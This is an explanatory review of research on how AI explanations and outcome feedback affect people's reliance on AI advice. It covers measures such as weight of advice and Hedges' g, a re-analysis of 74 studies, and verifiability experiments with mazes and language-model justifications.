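# Outcome feedback and explanations in human-AI decision-making: when explanations help people judge an AI's reliability

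## AI advice, explanations and outcome feedback: what is being studied

Many AI systems give advice, which here means any answer, prediction or recommendation given to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer a predicted risk of default, and can follow or reject it. Some advice will be wrong, so its value depends partly on whether the person can tell when to follow it. Researchers have studied two things that might help: explanations, which appear with the advice, and outcome feedback, which shows the person the correct answer after the decision.

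In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants read each man's and woman's age and race, their ratings of each other on six attributes such as attractiveness and sincerity, and a score for how well their interests matched. They then used a slider to estimate the likelihood from 0% to 100%. Later, they saw the same couple again with an AI's prediction on the same scale, and could revise their estimate. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the features behind the AI's prediction. After the revision, only some participants learned whether the couple had gone on a second date.

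The chart appears before the decision and concerns the couple on the screen. The outcome comes too late to help with that couple, but over a series of couples it shows how often the AI is right, and perhaps where it tends to go wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) use the existing literature to ask whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, and whether that depends on seeing the correct answers. Few studies in that literature give outcome feedback. It is plausible that feedback matters, because although an explanation might let a person check a piece of advice on the spot, its value might also become clear only after the person has seen how often the AI was right in earlier cases.

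### The usual experiment

Participants work through a series of cases, or trials, for which the researchers already know the correct answer. The researchers compare the scores of the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with the AI. They can then tell whether the advice helped people and whether the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled results from many such experiments, including only those that reported all three scores.

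To measure the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare people who get AI advice with an explanation to people who get the advice alone. If the comparison group works without AI, any difference could come from the advice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) therefore used two baselines, one with no AI and one with recommendations but no explanations. Feedback needs the same kind of comparison. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six groups, with three levels of explanation (none, a chart for the model as a whole, or a chart for the particular couple), each with and without feedback. This design can show whether feedback changes the effect of an explanation.

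Studies also differ in when they give feedback. The speed-dating study gave it after every decision in the second phase. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants learned the correct decision after each answer in a training phase, which gave them some experience of the AI before the main task.

Experiments also differ in when the advice appears. In a concurrent design, participants see the case and the advice together. In a sequential design, they answer alone, then see the advice and may change their answer. The sequential design lets researchers see what the advice changed, but it has drawbacks. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) notes that many real decisions include no independent human answer before the AI comes in, and that a first answer can act as an anchor on the second.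 Most researchers seem to accept these drawbacks. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used a sequential procedure and 4 a concurrent one (some used both). Nearly all of the studies recruited novices rather than people who make such decisions for a living.

Researchers can run these experiments without a real AI by writing the advice themselves. This "Wizard of Oz" design lets them fix in advance how often the advice is wrong. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that it can be hard to make such output realistic.

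### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is any information shown with an AI's advice to explain why the AI gave it. Feature weights show how much each piece of information counted towards the prediction. For a house price, the lot size and number of rooms might count for a lot and the distance to a school for little. Similar cases are earlier examples with known answers, such as comparable homes and their actual prices. Written arguments, by a model or a human expert, give reasons in ordinary language. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* also lists if-then rules and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals describe what would have changed the answer ("you would have received the loan if your income was higher by $10,000").

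Researchers can use several types of explanation with the same task. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants guessed whether a person's annual income was above or below $50,000, and saw both feature weights and similar cases during the study.

Feature weights can describe a single prediction or the model as a whole. A chart for the whole model is the same for every couple in the speed-dating task, so it cannot by itself show that a particular prediction is doubtful. The weights also do not always come from the model itself. For complex models, researchers often use a second procedure such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the AI's behaviour around one case and reports that model's weights. These weights are an approximation and may misdescribe how the AI reached its answer.

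A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that gives the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It is not an explanation, because it gives no reason for the answer. Researchers often compare the two because either might warn a person not to rely on a bad answer. A low score does this directly if the scores are reliable, but some deep learning models produce high scores for wrong answers.

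### Reliance and decision quality

Reliance is following the AI's advice, while trust is an attitude towards the AI. The two can differ, since someone short of time may follow a system they do not much trust.

In a single case, over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the same terms to totals, so that over-reliance means following a larger share of the advice than the share that is correct. A person who follows 70% of the advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time is neither over-relying nor under-relying by the second definition, but may still have accepted many wrong answers and rejected just as many correct ones.

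Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy matches its actual accuracy. Discrimination is the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who knows that the AI is right on 70 questions in 100, but has no idea which 70, has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

The table below extends an example by Schoeffer and colleagues. An AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 70 of them.

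| How the person uses the advice | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70 answers, no discrimination | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58 |
| Follows all 100 answers | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Follows 70 answers, some discrimination | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so the number of correct decisions is the right advice followed plus the wrong advice rejected. The person in the second row makes 12 more correct decisions than the person in the first, without distinguishing right advice from wrong at all, because they no longer overrule a source that is usually right. The person in the third row follows no more advice than the person in the first but gets 22 more questions right by choosing better which advice to follow.

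The general rule for someone without discrimination is short. If *a* is the share of advice that the person follows and *r* the share that is right, then

expected accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.7, this comes to 0.3 + 0.4*a*. Each 10-percentage-point increase in reliance adds 4 points of accuracy, up to the AI's own 70% when the person follows all of its advice. An explanation that only makes people more compliant will therefore look helpful in any experiment where the AI is better than chance and the researchers look only at accuracy.

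To do better than the AI, a person has to fix more of its mistakes than they introduce by overruling its right answers. In the third row, they fix 20 and introduce 10. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to overrule. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the analysis by Schoeffer and colleagues implies that anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice will be less accurate than the AI.

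The same researchers describe two hypothetical explanations that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%, again with an AI that is right 70% of the time. Without an explanation, people follow half of the AI's advice. With the first explanation, they follow only 30% of it, and all the advice they follow is correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and all the advice they reject is correct. Accuracy rises equally in both cases, but only the first explanation helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

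Researchers can distinguish such cases by reporting reliance on right and wrong advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with natural-language explanations, does this by splitting its trials by whether the AI was correct. A person who can discriminate between right and wrong advice follows the right advice more often. In the first row of the table, the person follows 70% of both, and in the second row 100% of both. In the third row, the person follows 86% of the right advice and 33% of the wrong advice.

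These rates don't show whether the advice changed anyone's answer, because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer unaided. A sequential design addresses this by recording people's answers before and after they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use the first answer: how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

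### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a person can also move part of the way towards the AI. The usual measure of this movement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose a participant first puts a couple's chance of a second date at 40%, the AI predicts 80%, and the participant settles on 60%. The participant has moved 20 of a possible 40 points, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant kept their first estimate, and 1 means they fully adopted the AI's.

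Measuring how much weight participants give the AI's advice requires their first estimate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer close to the AI's may reflect a large revision, or almost none if the participant's first estimate was already close. The weight is high in the first case and low in the second.

The measure can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example above, a final estimate of 30% would give −0.25, and one of 90% would give 1.25. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it can be unstable when the two are close. Someone who starts at 78%, sees a prediction of 80% and ends at 81% gets a weight of 1.5 for a shift of three points. To avoid this problem, Ahn and colleagues dropped trials in which the first estimate was within 15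 points of the AI's. Averages also need careful interpretation, a point that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* takes from earlier work on advice. A mean of 0.5 could come from people who always go halfway, or from people who ignore the advice on half of the trials and adopt it completely on the rest.

The formula does not include the correct answer, so a high weight can be wise or foolish. The measure predates current research on AI, and an example from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), a study of advice between people, illustrates this. Asked when the Suez Canal first opened, the respondent estimated 1905 and the adviser said 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so going halfway would have given an almost perfect answer, while adopting the advice outright would have been slightly worse than ignoring it. Ahn and colleagues call weights above 1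 "overtrust" and weights below 0 "undertrust". These terms differ from over-reliance and under-reliance, which depend on whether the advice was right.

### Synergy and Hedges' g

Human-AI synergy means that a person and an AI together perform better than either does alone. Vaccaro and colleagues write this as HAI > max(H, AI), where H, AI and HAI are the performance of the human, the AI and the combination. They call the easier condition, HAI > H, "human augmentation". "Negative synergy" has two meanings. Berger and colleagues use it whenever the combination does worse than the better of the two alone, which is the sense that matters for comparing explanations and feedback. The formal definition in the supplement to the 2024 review is narrower and requires the combination to do worse than both.

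Experiments score performance in different units, such as percentage correct, size of error or time taken. To put them on one scale, researchers use Hedges' g, a difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

g = *J* × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation.

The baseline is the better of the human and the AI for synergy, and the human alone for augmentation. The factor *J* corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate such differences. It is about 0.96 for two groups of 10 people and above 0.99 for two groups of 50, so it hardly matters in large experiments. For measures where less is better, such as errors, researchers reverse the sign so that a positive *g* always means the combination did better than the baseline.

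Suppose people alone get 70% of cases right, the AI gets 80%, and people with the AI get 77%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. People with the AI score 3 points lower than the AI alone, an effect size (g) of about −0.3, and 7 points higher than people alone, a g of about +0.7. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same experiment shows a fairly large gain over people alone and a small to medium loss compared with letting the AI decide. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of generative AI that AI agents keep up to date, reports both comparisons for this reason. Which matters more depends on the setting. The human alone may be the fairer baseline where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

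The value of g also depends on how much scores vary. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, the same 3-point shortfall would give a g of −0.6.

On yes-or-no questions, positive synergy is good evidence of discrimination, because people who lack discrimination cannot expect to exceed the AI's accuracy, however much advice they follow. Positive synergy is weaker evidence on numerical estimates. When the person errs in one direction and the AI in the other, as in the Suez question, always moving halfway to the AI's estimate can produce an answer more accurate than either, even if the person has no idea whose estimate is closer.

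## What 74 studies show when sorted by feedback and explanation

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. The researchers searched three databases for experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures of performance. About nine in ten effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose between options or gave a number. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

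On the measures these studies used, people with an AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74).

Explanations made little difference to average synergy. In their supplement, Vaccaro and colleagues report −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) across 142 effects with explanations and −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) across 228 without. They suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as how to divide a task between the person and the AI.

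Explanations could have helped in some settings and hurt in others even though the average difference was near zero. The results varied widely, and sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation between effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that some study features, such as explanations and the type of AI, matter in combination, but they had too few studies to check.

Synergy depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. Average synergy was 0.46 when people outperformed the AI (121 effects) and −0.54 when the AI outperformed people (249 effects). One experiment in the review, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI scored alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%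 alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. If so, any group of studies in which people are relatively skilled will tend to show more synergy, whatever else those studies have in common.

The 2024 review covers mostly older AI systems. In their October 2026 review of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues again found negative synergy, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) across the 171 effects that included a score for the AI alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the researchers report no such association for synergy. This pattern could arise if people followed a stronger AI more often without getting better at telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice. The researchers tested many features without correcting for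 the number of tests, and they do not report results for outcome feedback.

### Feedback in the same 74 studies

Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies from the 2024 review to see whether participants had any opportunity to learn. They argue that seeing outcomes helps people judge how accurate they and the AI are, and that explanations can draw attention to features that indicate when to rely on the AI. On this view, the negative average partly reflects how researchers design experiments. They cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argue that some experiments on AI advice give participants too little information to identify the correct response, even if they reason perfectly.

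Two members of a team of six independently read each study and coded each experimental condition. Julian Berger settled any disagreements. The team took the coding of explanations from the 2024 review's open data and also coded features that might help or hinder learning.

The preprint of the same article, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), describes this coding in more detail. The feedback code covers only the main task, so an experiment that showed the correct answers only during practice would count as having no feedback. Ten of the 74 studies had conditions with feedback in the main task, and these conditions supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. For 94 of the 98, people got feedback after every trial, and for the other four they got it after every 30 trials.

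None of the ten studies varied feedback, so none can show what would have happened without it on the same task with similar participants. Only three looked at how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. Feedback was even rarer in the 124 studies that Lai and colleagues surveyed in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. Berger and colleagues report that only 6 of them (5%) provided it.

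The typical study in the re-analysis had one session, no practice trials and a median of 30 trials in the main task. That is not much experience, even with feedback. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a participant will see only about nine mistakes in 30 trials from which to work out where it fails. The participant's estimate of its accuracy will have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, because √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.08, so even a careful participant could easily finish the experiment believing that the AI is right 60% or 80% of the time.

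### How to read the Bayesian results

To compare studies with and without feedback, Berger and colleagues used meta-regression, which relates the size of an effect to features of the study. In its simplest form, the model is

expected g = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × feedback,

where feedback is 1 if participants received it and 0 if they did not. The number *b*₀ is then average synergy without feedback, and *b*₁ is the difference between conditions with feedback and conditions without it.

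Fitting such a model requires assumptions, for example about whether journals have favoured certain results. Berger and colleagues used a Bayesian method that averages the estimates of many models, with and without an effect of feedback and with and without publication bias. Models that account better for the data get more weight. The resulting 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the models and their starting assumptions are sound.

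The method also produces Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much the data should shift the odds between two hypotheses, which here are that feedback makes a difference to synergy and that it makes none:

odds after seeing the data = Bayes factor × odds before.

The researchers gave the two hypotheses equal odds at the start. A Bayes factor of 21 then gives odds of 21 to 1, or a probability of about 95% that there is a difference. A factor of 2.36 raises that probability from 50% to only 70%. A factor of 1 leaves it at 50%, and a factor below 1 favours the hypothesis of no difference.

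The conclusion depends on the starting odds. Someone who thought it only 10% likely that feedback makes a difference would think it 70% likely after evidence with a Bayes factor of 21. The hypotheses are about whether synergy differs between two groups of studies, so even a very large Bayes factor would not show that feedback caused the difference.

### The results with and without explanations

Across all 370 effects, Berger and colleagues estimated average synergy at −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) without feedback and 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) with feedback. The difference was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69), with a Bayes factor of 2.36, which they call tentative evidence.

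They then analysed conditions with and without explanations separately. The table combines the article's results with estimates from the preprint's appendix. Each count of effects without explanations is the total minus the count with explanations.

| | No feedback | Feedback | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 effects | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 effects | 21 |
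| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10), 124 effects | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28), 74 effects | 0.59 |

The estimated difference in the top row is 0.60 (0 to 0.94). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this is a difference of 6 points, from about 3 points below the score of the better of the human and the AI to about 3 points above it. In the bottom row the estimates differ by about 0.12, and the Bayes factor slightly favours no difference but is too close to 1 to rule out a difference.

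The best-supported estimate in the table is the negative one for explanations without feedback. It draws on 148 effects, its interval excludes zero, and the Bayes factor for an effect in either direction is 17. The evidence that explanations with feedback produce positive synergy is weaker, because the corresponding Bayes factor is 4 and the interval includes a fair range of negative values. The difference between the two groups of studies is therefore more certain than the claim that people with explanations and feedback outperform the better of the human and the AI alone.

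The number of effects with explanations is also puzzling. The table has 172, but the supplement to the 2024 review has 142, even though Berger and colleagues took their coding of explanations from that review's data. The article does not explain the other 30.

Another problem is that the conclusion depends on comparing the two rows, but the article does not report a test of whether 0.60 is reliably larger than 0.12. Strong evidence of a difference in one group and weak evidence in the other are not enough to show that explanations change the effect of feedback, because the second group's results may simply be noisier. Given how wide the intervals are, such a test might well be inconclusive.

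Without feedback, average synergy was lower with explanations (−0.31) than without them (−0.14). With feedback, it was higher with explanations (0.30) than without them (−0.02). This pattern would be expected if explanations mislead people who cannot learn from outcomes and help people who can. But the intervals overlap in both cases, and the article has no direct test of these differences either.

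### Why a difference of 0.34 is only 84% likely to be positive

The article reports a credible interval of −0.01 to 0.69 for the overall difference, but only an 84% probability that the difference is positive. With a normal distribution and the same interval, that probability would be about 97%.

The explanation is probably that the 84% figure counts only the probability of a difference above zero, which leaves out the models in which feedback makes no difference. The preprint's appendix shows that Berger and colleagues used a "spike-and-slab" algorithm, which puts some probability on a difference of exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over a range of possible differences (the slab).

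The published numbers fit this account. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so about 2.5% lies below −0.01. If 84% lies above zero, about 13% must lie between −0.01 and zero. A smooth curve could not put that much probability in such a narrow range, but a spike at zero could. Most of the remaining 16% is therefore the probability that synergy is the same with and without feedback, and very little is the probability that synergy is lower with feedback.

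The same spike would explain why the interval for conditions with explanations starts at exactly 0. The probability of a positive difference in those conditions is 97%, which leaves about 3% at or below zero, slightly more than the 2.5% cut-off that sets the interval's lower end.

A Bayes factor of 2.36 implies only a 70% probability that feedback makes any difference, which is lower than the 84% probability of a positive difference because the two figures were calculated differently. The 84% comes from what the software calls conditional estimates, which appear to leave out models where average synergy is exactly zero. In many of those models, feedback also makes no difference, so leaving them out raises the probability of a positive one.

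### What else could produce the difference

The 24 effects with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies, led by Yasmeen Alufaisan, Gagan Bansal, Gaole He and Fumeng Yang. Their tasks included predicting whether offenders would reoffend, judging product reviews, answering questions from a law school admission test and identifying leaves. The preprint's appendix lists the number of effects for each study, but these numbers do not add up to 98 or separate conditions with explanations from those without. So it is unclear how the 24 effects are divided among the four studies, and most of them may come from one study.

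This matters because effects from the same study are not independent. They often share an AI, a task, a pool of participants and a control group, so an unusually favourable task would raise all of that study's effects. The statistical model accounts for effects that come from the same experiment, but four studies still cover little variety. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed one paper at a time from the full set of 74, average synergy stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. Berger and colleagues report no such check for the 24 effects, where removing a single study could change the estimate much more.

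The groups in the table also contain different studies. The group with explanations and feedback has four studies. The group with feedback but no explanations has ten, made up of conditions from those same four studies and six others that never used explanations. Those six used tasks such as screening baggage X-rays, predicting basketball games, sorting recyclables and translating computer code. The difference between 0.30 and −0.02 is therefore partly due to the different studies in each group. A fairer test of explanations would compare the conditions within each of the four studies, where everyone had the same task and received feedback.

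The relative skill of people and AI is perhaps the most worrying alternative explanation. In the 2024 review, average synergy was 1.00 higher when people were better than the AI than when the AI was better, a larger gap than the 0.60 that Berger and colleagues found for feedback. If nothing else affected synergy, people would have to be better than the AI in about a quarter of the effects without feedback to produce their average of −0.31, and in more than four-fifths of the effects with feedback to produce their average of 0.30. An imbalance that large would probably be noticed, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference.

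To address this objection, Berger and colleagues ran 12 further models, each adding one feature from the 2024 review alongside feedback. The effects had the same direction as before in all 12, which makes it less likely that one of those features explains the whole result.

It does not settle the matter, though. An effect can keep its direction but become much smaller, and the article does not report the sizes. Adding features one at a time also cannot rule out that several of them together produce the difference. The 2024 review collected the scores of people and AI, but its feature for relative skill records only which did better. An AI that was 1 point more accurate than people therefore counts the same as one that was 20 points more accurate. Studies with feedback might have used AI systems closer to people's level, which would leave more room for synergy, and a model with this yes-or-no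 feature would not account for that.

Even if feedback did cause the difference, it could have done so in several ways that average scores cannot distinguish. Berger and colleagues write that people can learn to "verify the AI's reliability" through feedback. Here, verifying means judging the AI by its track record, not checking a particular piece of advice. From that record, people might learn how much to trust the AI overall, or which kinds of cases it gets wrong. Feedback might also make them better at the task itself.

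Feedback should help most when it is accurate and prompt, and when the cases have visible features that predict the right answer. If any of these is missing, people may learn little from it. In three datasets with trial-by-trial records, people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

They also suggest that their estimate may be conservative. Most studies average over all trials, including early ones when participants had seen few outcomes, so later trials alone might show a larger benefit. This is reasonable if feedback raised synergy in these studies. If the studies with feedback instead had more favourable tasks or more skilled participants, the estimate could be too high, and using later trials would not correct it.

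The researchers softened their conclusion before publication. In May 2026 the preprint still said that explanations increase synergy "only" when people can learn through feedback. The article published that September replaced "only" with "mainly" and added that the results are correlational, and that causal conclusions require experiments that vary people's opportunities to learn. The change is justified, since a handful of studies could not show that explanations never help without feedback. But the "mainly" version is still a causal claim, and testing it requires experiments that randomly assign both explanations and feedback, as the speed-dating study did.

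## Two ways an explanation can reveal whether an AI is right

An explanation can help a person judge AI advice in two ways. It may contain enough information to verify the answer, as when an AI shows the working for a calculation. Or it may show what kind of answer it is, such as a diagnosis based mainly on the patient's age, which helps if the person knows how often the AI's answers of that kind have been right. People usually need outcome feedback to learn this track record, but not to verify an answer. If few explanations allow verification, that could be one reason explanations were associated with better results in the 74 studies only when people also got feedback.

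### Verifying a single answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement only to the extent that the explanations make the AI's answer easy to verify. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. A justification the AI came up with afterwards would be enough if the person could use it to confirm the answer.

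In their main example, an AI is asked whether a maze has a way through, and it answers yes and draws a path. Finding a path through a large maze takes a long time, but checking one is quick. People can accept the answers that pass the check and solve only the other mazes themselves, so they may do better than the AI even if it is often wrong. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are fast to check.

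The check can confirm the AI's answer but can't prove it wrong, because if the AI's path crosses a wall, there may still be another way through. A small change to the question can also remove the benefit. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest. A path to one exit doesn't show whether the others are farther away, so Fok and Weld predict that the explanation would help only if it included the shortest path to each exit.

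The same type of explanation can help people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source, the reader can verify the answer quickly. If an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the review goes on to call the film terrible.

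For many tasks in this literature, people can hardly verify the AI's answer. Nobody can look at the weights for age and past convictions and confirm that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome also depends on things that neither the person nor the AI can observe. An explanation might still expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this is rare, because an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. The answer can also be right even when the reason is bad, so a person who notices a bad reason still has to solve the case from scratch.

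As evidence for their theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published studies. In 21 of them, the explanations did not allow verification, and people with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification, and people with the AI did outperform both. In the other three, people with the AI outperformed both without verification, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. All 29 tasks fit the theory, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification. That judgment also leaves some room for interpretation, because they describe verification as a matter of degree.

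### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use a similar idea to predict when explanations reduce over-reliance. They expect people to weigh the effort and benefits of solving a problem alone, checking the AI's answer or simply accepting it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when checking it is much easier than solving the problem. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation was not much easier. For instance, reading an AI's argument about a logic question can take as much effort as answering the question.

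They tested this in five online experiments with a total of 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The main measure was how often people accepted a wrong answer.

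The first experiment compared the AI's answer alone with the answer plus the highlighted path, for mazes of three sizes.

| Maze size | Reduction in over-reliance with the path | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

These numbers are probably differences in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the largest mazes were almost six times higher without the path. Participants with the path were also more accurate in those mazes.

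The researchers concluded that the path made no difference in the smallest mazes, but that interval is too wide to rule out a large effect. The reported comparisons also do not directly test whether the effect grew with maze size.

The next three experiments support the theory better because they changed the effort of checking or the reward and compared results for mazes of the same size. Participants accepted more wrong answers when the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right") than when it drew the path, a difference of about 1.6 on the same scale. The written version was no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, participants never accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze also reduced over-reliance, by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46).

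The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller reward for a maze with both the answer and an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

Participants in the main experiments learned the correct answers during practice but not during the main task. In the small and medium mazes, for example, they practiced on four mazes alone and ten with the AI, which got two of the ten wrong, and then did 30 more without feedback. The researchers left out feedback in the main task to keep participants' opinion of the AI from changing.

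People can therefore reject wrong answers without seeing outcomes during the task, as the theory predicts. But participants had already seen in practice that the AI made mistakes, and may have noticed that its wrong answers came with a path through a wall. An experiment without any feedback would be a cleaner test. The explanations were also unusually good, since every wrong answer had a visible flaw. And the hypotheses were about over-reliance, so the experiments do not directly test Fok and Weld's claim about a person and an AI together outperforming either alone.

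### Arguments written by language models

Language models can justify their answers in ordinary language, and readers can in principle check these justifications step by step. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether the justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the average of readers' accuracy across four groups of answers, sorted by whether the answer is right and whether readers judge it correctly without the justification. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

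On five sets of maths and factual questions, the more accurate models tended to get lower scores, mostly because readers missed more of their wrong answers. Training a model to give responses that people prefer can have the same effect. After one small model was trained this way, readers' accuracy on the wrong answers that were hardest to spot fell from 0.72 to 0.60 on school maths problems. The researchers suspect that this training makes wrong arguments sound more convincing.

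The readers in these tests were other AI models. In a study with people, 19 undergraduates judged maths answers correctly 84% of the time without a justification and 81% with one, but the study is too small to show that justifications do harm. The students were also good at judging the answers unaided, so by the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a justification could save them little effort.

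Checking a long argument in small pieces might help. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out mathematically when a series of small checks is reliable. Suppose each check misses a false claim at most half the time, whatever the AI replies. If the person makes no mistakes, a false claim has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks. But the person could also mistakenly reject a true claim at any check. If they carry out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 77% chance of passing all five. The researchers ran simulations with AI models but no human participants, so how reliably people could do such checks is still unknown.

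### Learning which answers to trust

An explanation that doesn't let a person verify the AI's answer can still help if the person knows the AI's track record. Suppose an AI cites cue A in half of all cases and cue B in the other half. It is right 95% of the time when it cites A and 65% when it cites B. Without the AI, the person is right 75% of the time in both kinds of case.

| Strategy | Accuracy when the AI cites A | Accuracy when the AI cites B | Overall accuracy |
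|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follow the AI | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Follow only on A | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Follow only on B | 75% | 65% | 70% |

Following the AI only when it cites A is 5 points better than always following it, and the person doesn't have to verify anything. One in 20 answers that cite A is wrong, and the person doesn't know which.

Without feedback or prior knowledge, people can't tell from the explanation which cue to trust. If they pick one at random, they will average 77.5%, which is worse than the 80% they would get by always following the AI. Feedback alone is not enough either, because someone who sees only that the AI is right 80% of the time can do no better than to follow it every time. In this example, explanations lower accuracy without feedback and raise it with feedback. The estimates from the 74 studies follow a similar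 pattern, but the example shows only that track records could produce it.

How much feedback would a person need? Suppose they see the outcomes of ten cases with each cue and trust the cue that was right more often. The probability of choosing correctly is the sum, over every possible number *k*, of

P(A is right *k* times out of 10) × P(B is right fewer than *k* times out of 10).

This comes to 94%. The two cues tie 5% of the time, and B comes out ahead 1% of the time.

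Besides ranking the cues, the person has to learn that the AI is less accurate than they are when it cites B, which is harder. There is a 26% chance that the AI will get at least eight of ten such cases right and so appear more accurate than the person, who is right 75% of the time. If people know their own accuracy and follow the AI on a cue only when it did better than that in ten cases, they will find the best strategy 73% of the time, and their accuracy afterwards will average about 84%. With 50 cases for each cue, they would find it about 93% of the time.

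Few experiments last that long, and real explanations can differ in many more than two ways. With ten cues, a typical 30-trial experiment would include only about three cases of each, which is enough to rank a 95% cue above a 65% cue only 66% of the time.

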